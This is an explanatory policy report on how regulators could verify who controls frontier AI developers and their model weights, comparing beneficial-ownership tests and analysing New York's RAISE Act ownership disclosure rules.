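# Verifying who ultimately controls frontier AI developers and their model weights

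## What control of an AI developer means and why it matters

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Controlling one means having the power to decide what it trains, what it releases and which safety rules it follows. The people with that power may not appear on the share register, because a fund, a trust or another company may hold the shares for them. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, uses the common term "beneficial owners" for the individuals who own or control a business. Banks and tax offices have tried to identify beneficial owners for years, mostly to catch money launderers and tax evaders. Identifying who controls AI developers also matters for safety, because many of the developers' safety commitments are voluntary and the people in control could drop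 them.

### How a company is run

A company is a legal person. It owns property, signs contracts and owes duties in its own name, and it carries on when its owners change. Shareholders put in money and get shares in return, but they do not manage the business. They vote, usually once a year, to elect the directors who form the board. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions, such as selling the company. The executives run everything else. The company's founding document, the charter, sets these rules, and amending it normally takes a shareholder vote.

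In the simplest company, every share carries one vote and an equal claim on the profits, so someone with 60% of the shares gets 60% of the profits and picks the board. Frontier developers are seldom that simple, and different people can hold four things that go together in the simple case. Economic interest is a right to part of the profits, or of the price if the company is sold. Voting power is the share of shareholder votes a person can cast or direct. The right to choose directors usually follows the votes, though a charter can reserve board seats for one class of share or for an outside trust. Custody is the practical ability to copy, run, alter or delete an asset. An AI developer's most important asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and an engineer with the right access can have custody of them without owning any shares.

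SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, is a good example of how a shareholder's voting power can exceed their share of the equity. Tully (2026), in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*, reported that its Class B shares carry ten votes each and its Class A shares one, which would give Elon Musk 79% of the votes on 42% of the equity. Fortune (2026) took a figure of 85% from the company's own filing; the two figures probably differ because one was calculated before the sale of new shares and the other after. If one person held all the Class B shares and nothing else, owning a fraction x of the company would bring 10x / (10x + 1 − x) of the votes. That exceeds one half once x is above 1/11, so about 9% of the equity would be enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote. At 42% the formula gives 88%. Musk's reported figures are a little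 lower, presumably because other insiders also hold Class B shares.

A shareholder can also choose most of a company's directors without holding most of its votes. SpaceX told investors that Musk would elect a majority of the board through the Class B shares, and the remaining directors through the combined vote of both classes. He could therefore sell enough shares to lose his majority of the overall votes and still choose most of the directors, provided he kept most of the Class B shares.

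### The company, its compute and its weights

Verifying who controls a frontier AI developer involves checking who controls the company, its compute (the chips and data centres it uses to train and run models) and its model weights. Each needs a separate check because someone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model without the company's consent.

Take an invented developer, Larkfield AI. Its board has five seats.

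| Party | What it holds | What it can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pension fund | 70% of the profits, no votes | Sell its stake |
| Founder | 30% of the profits, all the ordinary votes | Elect two directors; block a charter change |
| Charitable trust | One special share | Appoint three directors, who can replace the chief executive |
| Cloud company | The data centre and chips that Larkfield rents | Cut off the compute, perhaps in breach of contract |
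| Foreign licensee | A full copy of the weights on its own servers | Run or alter the model, perhaps in breach of its licence |

Who controls Larkfield depends on the decision. Dropping a safety rule requires a board majority, so the trust controls that decision. The founder cannot dismiss the chief executive, but might be able to amend the charter and abolish the trust's special share, unless the charter gives the trust a veto. Outsiders cannot know whether it does without reading the charter. The pension fund has the most money invested but controls none of these decisions.

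The licensee does not appear on any share register. Larkfield still legally owns the copy abroad and can sue if the licensee removes the safeguards, but it cannot prevent their removal.

### Who can undo a safety commitment

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which state what dangers they will test for and how they will respond to any they find. A framework can become ineffective if the company rewrites it, new directors replace those who adopted it, or the weights go to a company that never made the promise.

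Developers commonly rewrite their own safety policies, and doing so requires no takeover. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary, lists nine versions in its change log between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. In one major rewrite, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training past a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. Consultation is weaker than a veto, so on paper a majority of directors can withdraw the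 entire policy.

This case suggests that identifying who controls a developer does not necessarily protect its commitments. Outsiders could find out who ran Anthropic, but the company dropped the pledge anyway. That information did make clear whose decision it was.

Formal power over the board can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was responsible for keeping the company to its mission, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days, as Lawfare recounts. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him but could not keep him out, and even an accurate list of legal powers would not have shown this.

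xAI is the example of a developer that actually changed hands. It issued xAI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) on 31 December 2025. Some five weeks later Musk announced that SpaceX had bought the company. According to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and gave its investors 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. The power to choose who runs xAI passed to its new parent, whose board Musk elects. So the legal owner changed completely while the person at the head of both companies stayed the same. A record of legal owners would show a revolution here, and a record that traced ownership through to people would show rather little.

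In June 2026, xAI (2026) published a new version of its framework, warning that it "may change [its] approach over time". The December version covered two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The June version names four domains, including harmful manipulation, and its footnotes credit the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If anything outside the company shaped the revision, it was more likely European regulation than the new owner.

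When a whole company changes hands, its framework at least goes with it. If only the weights are sold or licensed, the buyer has made no commitments unless the contract includes them. Security measures do not help much either. xAI lists encryption of the weights, role-based access and real-time monitoring, but these are meant to prevent unauthorised transfers, and a transfer ordered by the owners is authorised.

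### Whether the law makes the controller irrelevant

The discussion so far has treated safety as depending on what the people in charge are willing to do. A legal duty, by contrast, binds the company itself, which remains the same legal person whoever owns it.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI law apply to large developers as companies, rather than to particular models or their uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI. Their main objection to model-based rules is that models change too fast; the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the computing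 threshold in a bill that California's governor vetoed the same month.

They also point to dangers that do not come from any one model. Examples include a developer that guards a valuable algorithm badly, fails to vet its staff, or "secretly or opaquely abolishes a core internal governance mechanism". They compare this to banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, so regulators largely supervise the institution rather than its individual products.

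Some of this is already law. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), California requires certain frontier developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available, send the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. They must also follow their published framework or face civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws. New York's RAISE Act adds duties from January 2027. None of these laws stopped covering xAI when it became part of SpaceX. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors about xAI's exposure to the Californian, New York and European rules. California could enforce its rules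 against xAI without knowing who ultimately controls the company.

This argument seems right for duties that a statute spells out, but it does not remove the question of control. One reason appears in Ball and Ramakrishnan's own paper, which considers a developer that splits its research spending among several companies so that none crosses the threshold. They answer that the law has dealt with such tricks before, for instance through the common-control tests of banking regulation, which look at whether the same party controls several companies. They add that so few firms could credibly claim to be at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be obvious. That may be true, but nobody can apply a common-control test without facts about who controls each company, so even a regime that targets the entity has to collect some of those facts.

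Developers also write their own commitments, including the framework that SB 53 requires. Anthropic covers the Californian requirements in separate compliance documents, while its scaling policy, which contained the pause pledge, remains voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares AI governance arrangements including the EU's AI Act and American rules for medical AI, rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design. The laboratories define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results, and there is no forum where they must justify a decision. If no outsider can hold a company to its word, it is important to know who inside could break it and whether a sale is about to replace those people.

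Foreign direction is even harder to address through duties on companies, because penalties fall on the company and only after the event. Someone abroad who can pressure a director or an engineer may want the weights and not care about the fine, and no court order will recover a copy that has left the country. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in safety contracts. A laboratory facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to a jurisdiction beyond the contract's reach. Directors and owners make those decisions, and a regulator who knows who they are has some chance of anticipating the move.

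A developer's internal activity is also difficult to observe. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and some of them only internally. They warn that this could let power build up undetected. A rule about public releases would miss much of this internal use, so oversight would need to focus on the people with access to the systems and those who can give them orders.

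A developer's commitment can be worth something even if no one knows who controls the company, as long as a statute fixes what the commitment requires and a regulator can see whether the company complies. Many of the commitments developers have made do not yet meet both conditions.

### Publishing who can stop a system

In their October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish part of the answer to who controls them. They define control more narrowly than company lawyers do, as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome, with accountability if they fail to do so. They separate technical control, whether anyone can monitor and stop the system, from institutional control, whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide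 to stop it.

Under the proposal, each laboratory would publish a "governance map" showing who holds a short list of powers, such as stopping a training run above a stated amount of computing, stopping the release of a model above a stated capability, and keeping AI agents inside their test environment. The map would also show who can override the holder of each power and which body must be told about the override. It would give a person's name rather than a committee's, because a committee cannot be asked afterwards why it agreed. It would also include evidence that somebody has used or tested the stop, or a plain admission that nobody has.

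A laboratory could make such a map next week without a new law, which is the proposal's main attraction. Its weakness is that the laboratory would be describing itself. The proposal calls for an independent body to judge such answers, but none exists. Its authors concede that a map also shows outsiders where to apply pressure. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

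The entry on overrides is the most useful for tracing control. Suppose Larkfield names its head of safety as the person who can halt a training run. The chief executive can dismiss the head of safety, the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the trust appoints most of the board, so anyone tracing the overrides upwards has to look beyond the laboratory to the charter. The map would not include the foreign licensee, because nobody at Larkfield can switch off its copy.

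## Choosing a legal test of control

Tracing who can overrule a laboratory's head of safety, and who can overrule those people in turn, produces a list of people with some power over the company. A regulator then needs a legal test to decide which of them count as controlling it. Legislators wrote most of the existing tests to fight money laundering, and one to warn shareholders that somebody is building up a large stake. The tests differ so much that two regulators looking at the same AI developer could identify entirely different people.

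### The five main tests

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its Recommendation 24 requires countries to have accurate, up-to-date information on who owns and controls companies. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* defines a beneficial owner as an individual who "ultimately owns or controls" a customer of a bank or similar business, or who has "ultimate effective control" over a company. Countries may set an ownership threshold of up to 25%, but they should also identify anyone who controls a company with a smaller stake. If no one meets the definition, the bank or other reporting business records the most senior manager instead, but this does not make the manager a beneficial owner.

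The United Kingdom's term is "person with significant control", or PSC. Under Schedule 1A of the *Companies Act 2006*, a person qualifies by meeting any one of five conditions:

1. holding more than 25% of the shares, directly or indirectly;
2. holding more than 25% of the voting rights, directly or indirectly;
3. holding the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board;
4. having the right to exercise, or actually exercising, "significant influence or control" over the company;
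5. having such influence over a trust or partnership that itself meets one of the other conditions.

The US Corporate Transparency Act has two tests for who counts as a company's beneficial owner, set out in Cadwalader's *Redline of 31 CFR Part 1010* (2025), a law firm's marked-up copy of the implementing rule. The first covers anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of the ownership interests. The second covers anyone with "substantial control", which means every senior officer, anyone with authority over the appointment or removal of a senior officer or most of the board, and anyone with substantial influence over important decisions. Few companies now have to apply these tests, because in August 2026 the Treasury permanently exempted American companies and American owners from reporting (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*,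 2026). It also said it would delete the data it already held on American individuals. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

A new European Union anti-money-laundering regulation will apply from 10 July 2027, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, sets the ownership threshold at 25% and requires companies to look for control by other means "independently of and in parallel to" ownership.

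American securities law uses the same term, beneficial owner, for something else. It covers anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell a share, according to *Determination of beneficial owner* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The duty to report starts above 5% of a class of registered voting shares and applies automatically. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, considered a customer who ordered 4.9% of a company but whose broker mistakenly bought more than 5%. They concluded that the customer still had to file, despite refusing to pay for the excess and telling the broker to sell it.

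| Test | Ownership figure | Operative words on control | People acting together | Rights to get shares later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FATF standard | Each country chooses, up to 25% | "ultimate effective control" | Countries may combine their holdings | Countries should consider convertible debt |
| UK PSC conditions | More than 25% of shares or votes | "significant influence or control" | Each counts as holding the combined stake | Count once usable, or if the holder controls the trigger |
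| US Corporate Transparency Act | At least 25% of votes or value | "substantial influence over important decisions" | No rule for adding stakes, but an arrangement can amount to control | Count as if already used |
| EU regulation | 25% or more of shares, votes or profit rights | "significant influence and impose relevant decisions" | Count if they share a majority of votes | No mention in the core definitions |
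| US securities law | More than 5% of a registered voting class | "power to vote, or to direct the voting of" | A group counts as one person | Count within 60 days, or at once if the aim is control |

### A percentage or actual influence

A percentage threshold is easy to check against a share register, but just as easy to avoid. *Beneficial ownership in law*, published by Open Ownership, a nonprofit that advises governments on ownership registers, warns that people with something to hide will reduce their shareholdings to get below the threshold. Even when nobody is trying to avoid it, a company may have no shareholder who reaches it. FATF points out that this can happen under a 20% threshold with only six shareholders. Small differences in wording matter too. If four people hold exactly 25% each, all of them are beneficial owners under the EU regulation, but none meets the UK's share condition.

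Tests of influence are meant to fill this gap. The British government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) explains that a person has control if they can direct a company's activities, and significant influence if they can ensure that it generally does what they want. One example is a founder who has sold most of their shares but whose voting advice the majority shareholders always or almost always follow. Another is a director who owns assets or has relationships vital to the business and uses them to sway its decisions. This second example seems relevant to frontier AI developers, given Sam Altman's return to OpenAI.

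Informal control is harder to prove than share ownership. An official can establish from a single document that someone holds 26% of the shares, but showing that shareholders nearly always follow a founder's advice requires years of voting records and some knowledge of private conversations. FATF accepts that informal control is harder to detect and will matter less in the routine collection of ownership data.

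Vetoes fall between the two kinds of test. Under the British guidance, an absolute veto over the business plan, meaning one the holder can use without consulting anyone, makes its holder a PSC. A veto that protects a minority investor usually does not. The guidance treats vetoes over changing the company's constitution, changing the fundamental nature of its business and winding it up as protective. That makes sense for an ordinary company, where such vetoes mostly stop the majority from cheating the minority, but it misses a good deal of the control someone can have over an AI developer. For example, if a trust appoints the directors who guard the safety policy, whoever can block a charter change can keep that trust in place.

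The American rule comes closer to what a safety regulator would want, because it lists decisions, including the sale or other transfer of "any principal assets" and amendments to "significant policies or procedures". Read literally, the rule covers anyone with substantial influence over selling the model weights or rewriting the safety framework, though the drafters presumably had neither in mind. When the definition was still a proposal, the fund industry's association, ICI (2023), called it overly broad and confusing, and predicted unintended violations and less useful information for law enforcement. The complaint has some force, because "substantial influence" has no natural lower limit and a cautious company might list a dozen executives.

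### Votes, profits and future shares

A test based on votes identifies people who hold control through shares with extra votes, such as SpaceX's ten-vote shares. A test based on economic interest identifies people who may have leverage without votes, but also many who have no leverage. Most of the tests count both in some form, but in different ways.

The UK's share condition can miss an investor who receives most of a company's profits, because it measures the nominal value of the shares, which the company assigns when it creates them. Suppose a founder holds 100 shares with a nominal value of £1 each, an investor holds 1,000 non-voting shares with a nominal value of 1p each, and every share gets the same dividend. The investor receives ten elevenths of the profits but holds only £10 of the £110 nominal capital, or about 9%, and so meets neither the 25% share condition nor the 25% voting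 condition. The EU regulation would cover the investor through the right to a share of profits. The American rule would too, because for companies with shares it uses the person's percentage of the votes or of the total value, whichever is greater.

Rights to acquire shares in the future matter in young companies, which often borrow money on terms that let the lender take shares instead of repayment. The Corporate Transparency Act rule treats an option as if its holder had already exercised it. The rule's exception for creditors does not apply to such a lender, since it covers only people whose rights are limited to a fixed sum of money and protections for that sum. An American banking rule, eCFR's *Control over securities*, also counts shares that someone could obtain by conversion. Securities law counts shares only once the person can acquire them within 60 days, unless the person obtained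 the right in order to influence control, in which case they count immediately.

British law mainly counts control that exists now. Its 25% conditions apply to issued shares and the votes attached to them, so a convertible loan alone does not meet them. A right that someone can use only in certain circumstances, such as a right to replace the board after a missed repayment, counts only once those circumstances have arisen or if the holder can bring them about. This keeps remote possibilities off the register, but the public may learn of a change of control only after it has happened, even if a contract fixed the date years earlier.

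### People who act together

Two shareholders who each fall below a threshold may still control a company if they vote together. Under British law, shareholders have a "joint arrangement" if they agree to exercise "all or substantially all" of their rights jointly in a way settled beforehand, and each then counts as holding the combined stake. The agreement need not be legally enforceable, and an understanding or custom is enough if it has some stability. Agreements about directors are common among investors in start-ups, but one that covers only the election of directors would probably not meet the "substantially all" requirement.

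The EU regulation sets a higher threshold, under which people acting in concert must share a majority of the votes to always count as having control. Voting arrangements below that level may still amount to control, depending on the company. US securities law treats people who act as a group when buying, holding or selling shares as one person. Because shareholders also talk to each other for ordinary reasons, the SEC (2023) issued guidance on how the group standard applies to common kinds of shareholder engagement.

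### One company under five tests

Penhallow AI is an invented developer with 100 shares that carry one vote each. Two investors hold 24 shares apiece. A third holds four shares, which carry an absolute veto over the business plan under the company's charter. Twenty-four employees, including the chief executive, hold two each. A lender has the right to convert a loan into 50 new shares, starting nine months from now. All of them are individuals, and none has any influence beyond what is described here. The table does not account for exemptions and uses a FATF threshold of 25%. Its last column is based on the assumption that Penhallow has registered its shares with the SEC.

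| Person | FATF | UK | Corporate Transparency Act | EU | US securities law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 24% investor, voting independently | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| The same two, with a pact covering all their votes | Country's choice | Yes | Probably, through influence | Perhaps | Yes |
| 4% investor with the veto | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lender | Country's choice | Not until conversion | Yes | Probably not until conversion | In about seven months, sooner if the aim is control |
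| Chief executive | Only if nobody else qualifies | No | Yes | No | No |

Without a pact, British law identifies only the investor with the veto. Securities law identifies the two large investors but not the veto holder. Neither identifies the lender, who could become Penhallow's largest shareholder within a year.

After conversion there are 150 shares. The lender holds a third of them and each large investor holds 16%. The investors in the pact now have 32% of the votes between them, down from 48% and slightly less than the lender has alone. The lender is now a beneficial owner under every test in the table. The veto holder's stake has fallen to 2.7%, but its veto is as strong as before.

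The chief executive's row shows a difference in purpose. Under British law, being a director or managing director does not by itself make someone a PSC, because a register of owners that repeated the list of directors would add little. The American rule automatically includes senior officers. A safety regulator wants to know who runs the laboratory, but can usually find that out without an ownership law.

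### The argument for 5%, or for no threshold

Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register* describes civil society organisations as generally favouring lower thresholds or none. The main argument for this position is that people can keep any stake below the threshold secret. At 25%, someone who wants to stay hidden can own nearly a quarter of a company. At 5%, they would need at least five cooperating holders for a comparable stake, and each additional holder increases the risk of exposure. With no threshold, reducing a stake doesn't avoid disclosure, so an owner who wants to stay hidden has to lie or find a nominee.

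Some existing rules encourage or allow lower ownership thresholds. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which sets disclosure standards for oil, gas and mining, encourages countries to use a threshold of 10% or less. It also requires them to ask for the holdings of politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public positions, however small the stake. The EU regulation lets the European Commission set a lower threshold, normally no more than 15%, for categories of company with a higher risk of money laundering, so AI developers could not qualify just because their models are dangerous.

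Opponents reply that low thresholds cost more and identify people with no power. Open Ownership itself accepts that extremely low thresholds may take too much labour or money without giving useful insight, and prefers a level that fits the risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the American rollback by saying it removed a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners".

Neither objection is strong against a 5% threshold for frontier developers. There are very few such companies, so the objection about burdening millions of small businesses does not apply. If each share counts towards only one person, at most 19 people can each hold more than 5% of a company. Counting votes and profits separately raises the limit to 38, and shared voting power could push it higher, but an official could still read the list of names in an afternoon. Without a threshold there would be no such limit,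 and a developer that pays its staff partly in shares might have to report thousands of engineers, none of whom could change its decisions.

Privacy is a better objection. A report under the Corporate Transparency Act rule contains a person's date of birth, home address, and passport or other identity number, with an image of the document. These details would help anyone who wants to bribe or threaten a shareholder in an AI company. But this is mainly an argument about who should see the data. *For Whose Benefit* (Keatinge and Moiseianko, 2024) describes a public disagreement between the UK, which opened its register to everyone, and some of its overseas territories, which want to give the information only to state authorities. A regulator could collect information on holdings down to 5%, keep addresses and identity documents confidential, and publish only the names of people with real power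 over the company.

### Errors with a venture-funded developer

The shareholders of a typical venture-funded developer are its founders, funds that bought in at successive rounds, and employees with small stakes. Many of the funds hold less than 25%, but they can usually veto a sale or a charter change and choose one or two directors.

The British test would miss most of these funds because their stakes are too small, their vetoes look like minority protection, and they hold less than a majority of board seats. It also excludes people who only invest in a limited partnership, the usual form of a venture fund, which seems right because they do not run the fund. But it would list a departed co-founder who kept 26% of the shares and has not attended a meeting in years.

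By contrast, the EU regulation treats "relevant veto rights" attached to shares as control, but its core definitions do not specify which vetoes are relevant. On a broad reading, the people behind every fund with a standard veto would be listed as having control, even if they had never considered using the veto.

US securities law does not apply while a developer is private, which may be when it adopts its charter and first safety commitments. Once the developer has registered shares, the 5% rule covers fund managers who can sell their shares but have no interest in how the company behaves. The rule would probably miss a trust that chooses most of the directors through one special share.

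The Corporate Transparency Act has the most suitable definition of control but the worst coverage. Even before the March 2025 rollback, it exempted any company with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, an office there and more than $5 million in annual American receipts. That would exclude almost any established developer. A new laboratory with billions in funding but no sales would have had to report until the rollback.

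All the tests except the securities rule also define a beneficial owner as a human being. If a listed technology group holds 30% of a developer and no individual controls the group, that stake has no beneficial owner under those tests. The group's board still decides how to vote the shares, so a regulator needs the group's name as well.

The most useful test for AI developers would probably combine a 5% threshold covering votes, profits and convertible rights with a list of decisions to which no threshold applies. The list would include dismissing the chief executive, changing the charter, withdrawing the safety framework and transferring the weights. Britain could do part of this without a new Act. If Parliament approves, ministers can change the 25% figure by regulation and add conditions that describe a broadly similar level of control. But the PSC rules cover only companies registered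 in the UK, so they would largely miss a developer with an American parent.

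## Collecting ownership declarations from AI developers

From 1 January 2027, New York will require the largest AI developers, including those incorporated elsewhere, to declare their owners to the state. The requirement is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The section is about a page long and does not define several of its most important terms.

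### Who has to file

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer must also pay its share of the state's cost of administering the Act. Filing is therefore a condition of doing business, but it is not a licence, and the section gives the state no power to reject a developer because of who owns it.

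The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, or anyone under the same control. This definition brings in a small laboratory with a rich parent company, but it is slightly circular because the state may have to know who controls a laboratory before it can tell whether the laboratory must declare its owners.

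A laboratory with billions in funding but no sales does not have to file unless its affiliates have enough revenue. The RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that two New York legislators introduced at the end of October 2026, would change the test. According to *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), it would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, whether or not they have released a product. State-licensed examiners would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments. Fox-Sowell does not mention examiners checking who owns the company.

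### The two lists of owners

A developer has to list its owners if it or its ultimate parent is "a privately or closely held company". The list covers everyone who beneficially owns an interest of 5% or more when the developer files. A second list covers anyone who held that much in the previous five years and no longer does. The second list is useful because it includes investors who sell just before the filing date and founders who have transferred a stake to someone else.

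The Act does not define "interest" or "beneficially own", and who gets listed can depend on how those terms are read. In the invented example of Larkfield AI, the founder has votes and a right to profits, while the pension fund has only a right to profits. Larkfield would list only the founder if "interest" means votes, but would add the pension fund if it means profits. The charitable trust that appoints three of the five directors would probably not be listed under either reading, because its one special share carries hardly any profits or ordinary votes.

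The section also requires only the owners' names. On a literal reading, a developer can file a list that doesn't distinguish a 6% holder from a 60% holder.

The list also doesn't have to trace ownership back to human beings. It covers "persons or entities", and the Act's definition of a person includes companies and partnerships, so a developer could argue that naming a fund is enough. The definition also includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might allow the state to treat two allied investors with 3% each as a single 6% holder. The definition leaves out governments, perhaps by accident. A foreign government with a direct stake of 5% would presumably count as an entity on the current list, but the list of former owners mentions only persons, so a government that sold its stake last year might not appear.

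For a publicly traded developer, or one whose ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50% and there is no look-back. A developer that lists its own shares therefore moves from the 5% rule to the 50% rule, which matters for Anthropic. At most two holders can meet the 50% threshold, and a listed company with scattered shareholders would file an empty list. A reasonable defence of this rule is that the 5% reporting duty in federal securities law already covers listed companies, but New York's office would have to find those filings itself.

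xAI is a harder case. Suppose its parent, SpaceX, is publicly traded. xAI would certainly have to name SpaceX, which owns all of it. Elon Musk has most of SpaceX's votes but less than half of its equity, so he passes the 50% threshold only if "interest" means votes. However, xAI is itself a closely held company with a single shareholder, so it also fits the wording of the 5% rule, under which Musk would probably appear on either measure. The section does not specify which rule applies when a private developer has a listed parent. Several of the developers that New York most wants to cover are built this way, so the state should settle the point early.

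### Renewal and penalties

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the frontier model is transferred or there is a "material change" to the information. The section does not define "material" or set a specific deadline for early renewal, although the same Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

The reference to a transfer of the model is useful because most ownership rules concern only shares. But it applies only when ownership changes, and someone can receive a full copy of the weights without becoming their owner. Larkfield's foreign licensee runs its own copy while Larkfield keeps legal title, so the licence would not trigger a renewal.

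If a developer does not file, or does not correct false information, the state can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. Over a year that comes to $365,000, or 0.073% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. The attorney general can separately seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a developer fails to transmit a document the Act requires. If a court agreed that this includes ownership statements, the total for the first year could reach $1.365 million, about one day's revenue for the same developer.

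A developer that badly wanted to hide an owner could easily afford the fine. The ban on operating without a current statement could be much more serious, but section 1428 does not provide for an order to stop work. The embarrassment of being caught is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, at least for a company that sells to governments and banks.

### The form and the office

The office in charge is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within New York's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The article does not give the questions on the form.

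Those questions matter more than usual because the Act lets the office decide most of them. A statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can also make rules. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, reads the Act as allowing the department to require additional information. The easiest way to improve section 1428 would therefore be to improve the form. DIGIT could probably ask for each stake's share of votes and profits, and for the people behind each fund, without going back to the legislature. It could define "interest" in the same rule.

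DIGIT is new and seems to be very small. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September, seven weeks before the portal opened (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company, joined as deputy director. The state does not appear to have published a headcount since. DIGIT will also handle incident reports and quarterly risk assessments. When Hochul first proposed the office, National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) described a remit covering digital safety and technology governance generally.

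One lawyer may be enough to read the statements, because so few companies qualify, but checking their accuracy is harder. Section 1428 penalises false information but does not require anyone to look for it. An office with few staff and no stated duty to verify the statements will probably accept them unless a journalist or a disgruntled shareholder contradicts them.

### Publication and investor confidentiality

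The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the Act is unclear on whether it can also publish their owners. The section forbids the office to include the contact details of the company's representatives. That ban would hardly be necessary if the list contained only company names, so the drafters may have expected the office to publish the whole statement.

Someone could also request the ownership statements under New York's public-records law. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and reports on the risks of internal use from that law, but not ownership statements. The Act's provisions on redacting trade secrets cover the safety documents that developers publish themselves and don't extend to section 1428. A request might still fail, because the public-records law has general exceptions for trade secrets and personal privacy.

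Investors have some reason to object to publication, since a fund may have promised its clients confidentiality, and competitors can see from published holdings where it is investing. Both objections are weak if the holdings are disclosed only to the regulator, and the largest investors in AI developers often announce their deals themselves.

The uncertainty is harder to defend, because an investor that does not know whether its name will become public has an incentive to keep its stake at 4.9% or to invest through several vehicles. DIGIT could remove some of that incentive by deciding before the January deadline what it will release.

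### What other AI laws require

California's SB 53 does not require a disclosure statement of this kind, according to Davis Polk. It applies to largely the same companies as New York's RAISE Act because both laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. California therefore receives a developer's safety framework and risk assessments without a list of the people who could withdraw them.

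*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, groups Illinois's SB 315 with the Californian and New York laws as part of an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks. Checking whether a company follows its framework gives little reason to examine its share register. CSIS also reports that the core elements of the state laws are inspiring a possible federal bill. If Congress adopts only what the state laws have in common, a federal law would probably omit the ownership statement.

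The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built and tested the models, and those with the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers. These duties concern the models, not the developers' shareholders. Under the accompanying code of practice, providers are asked to give their legal name and divide responsibility clearly among their managers. The code includes a role called "systemic risk ownership", but this refers to the manager in charge of a risk, not to shareholding.

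The United States briefly had a federal rule that covered what New York leaves out. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply. The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and their measures for protecting them. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

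The word "possession" was important because it covers a copy that someone holds but doesn't own. Under the order, Larkfield would have had to report its foreign licensee's copy but not name its founder. Under Section 1428, it would have to name its founder but not report the copy. Neither rule would cover the contract that lets a cloud company cut off Larkfield's chips.

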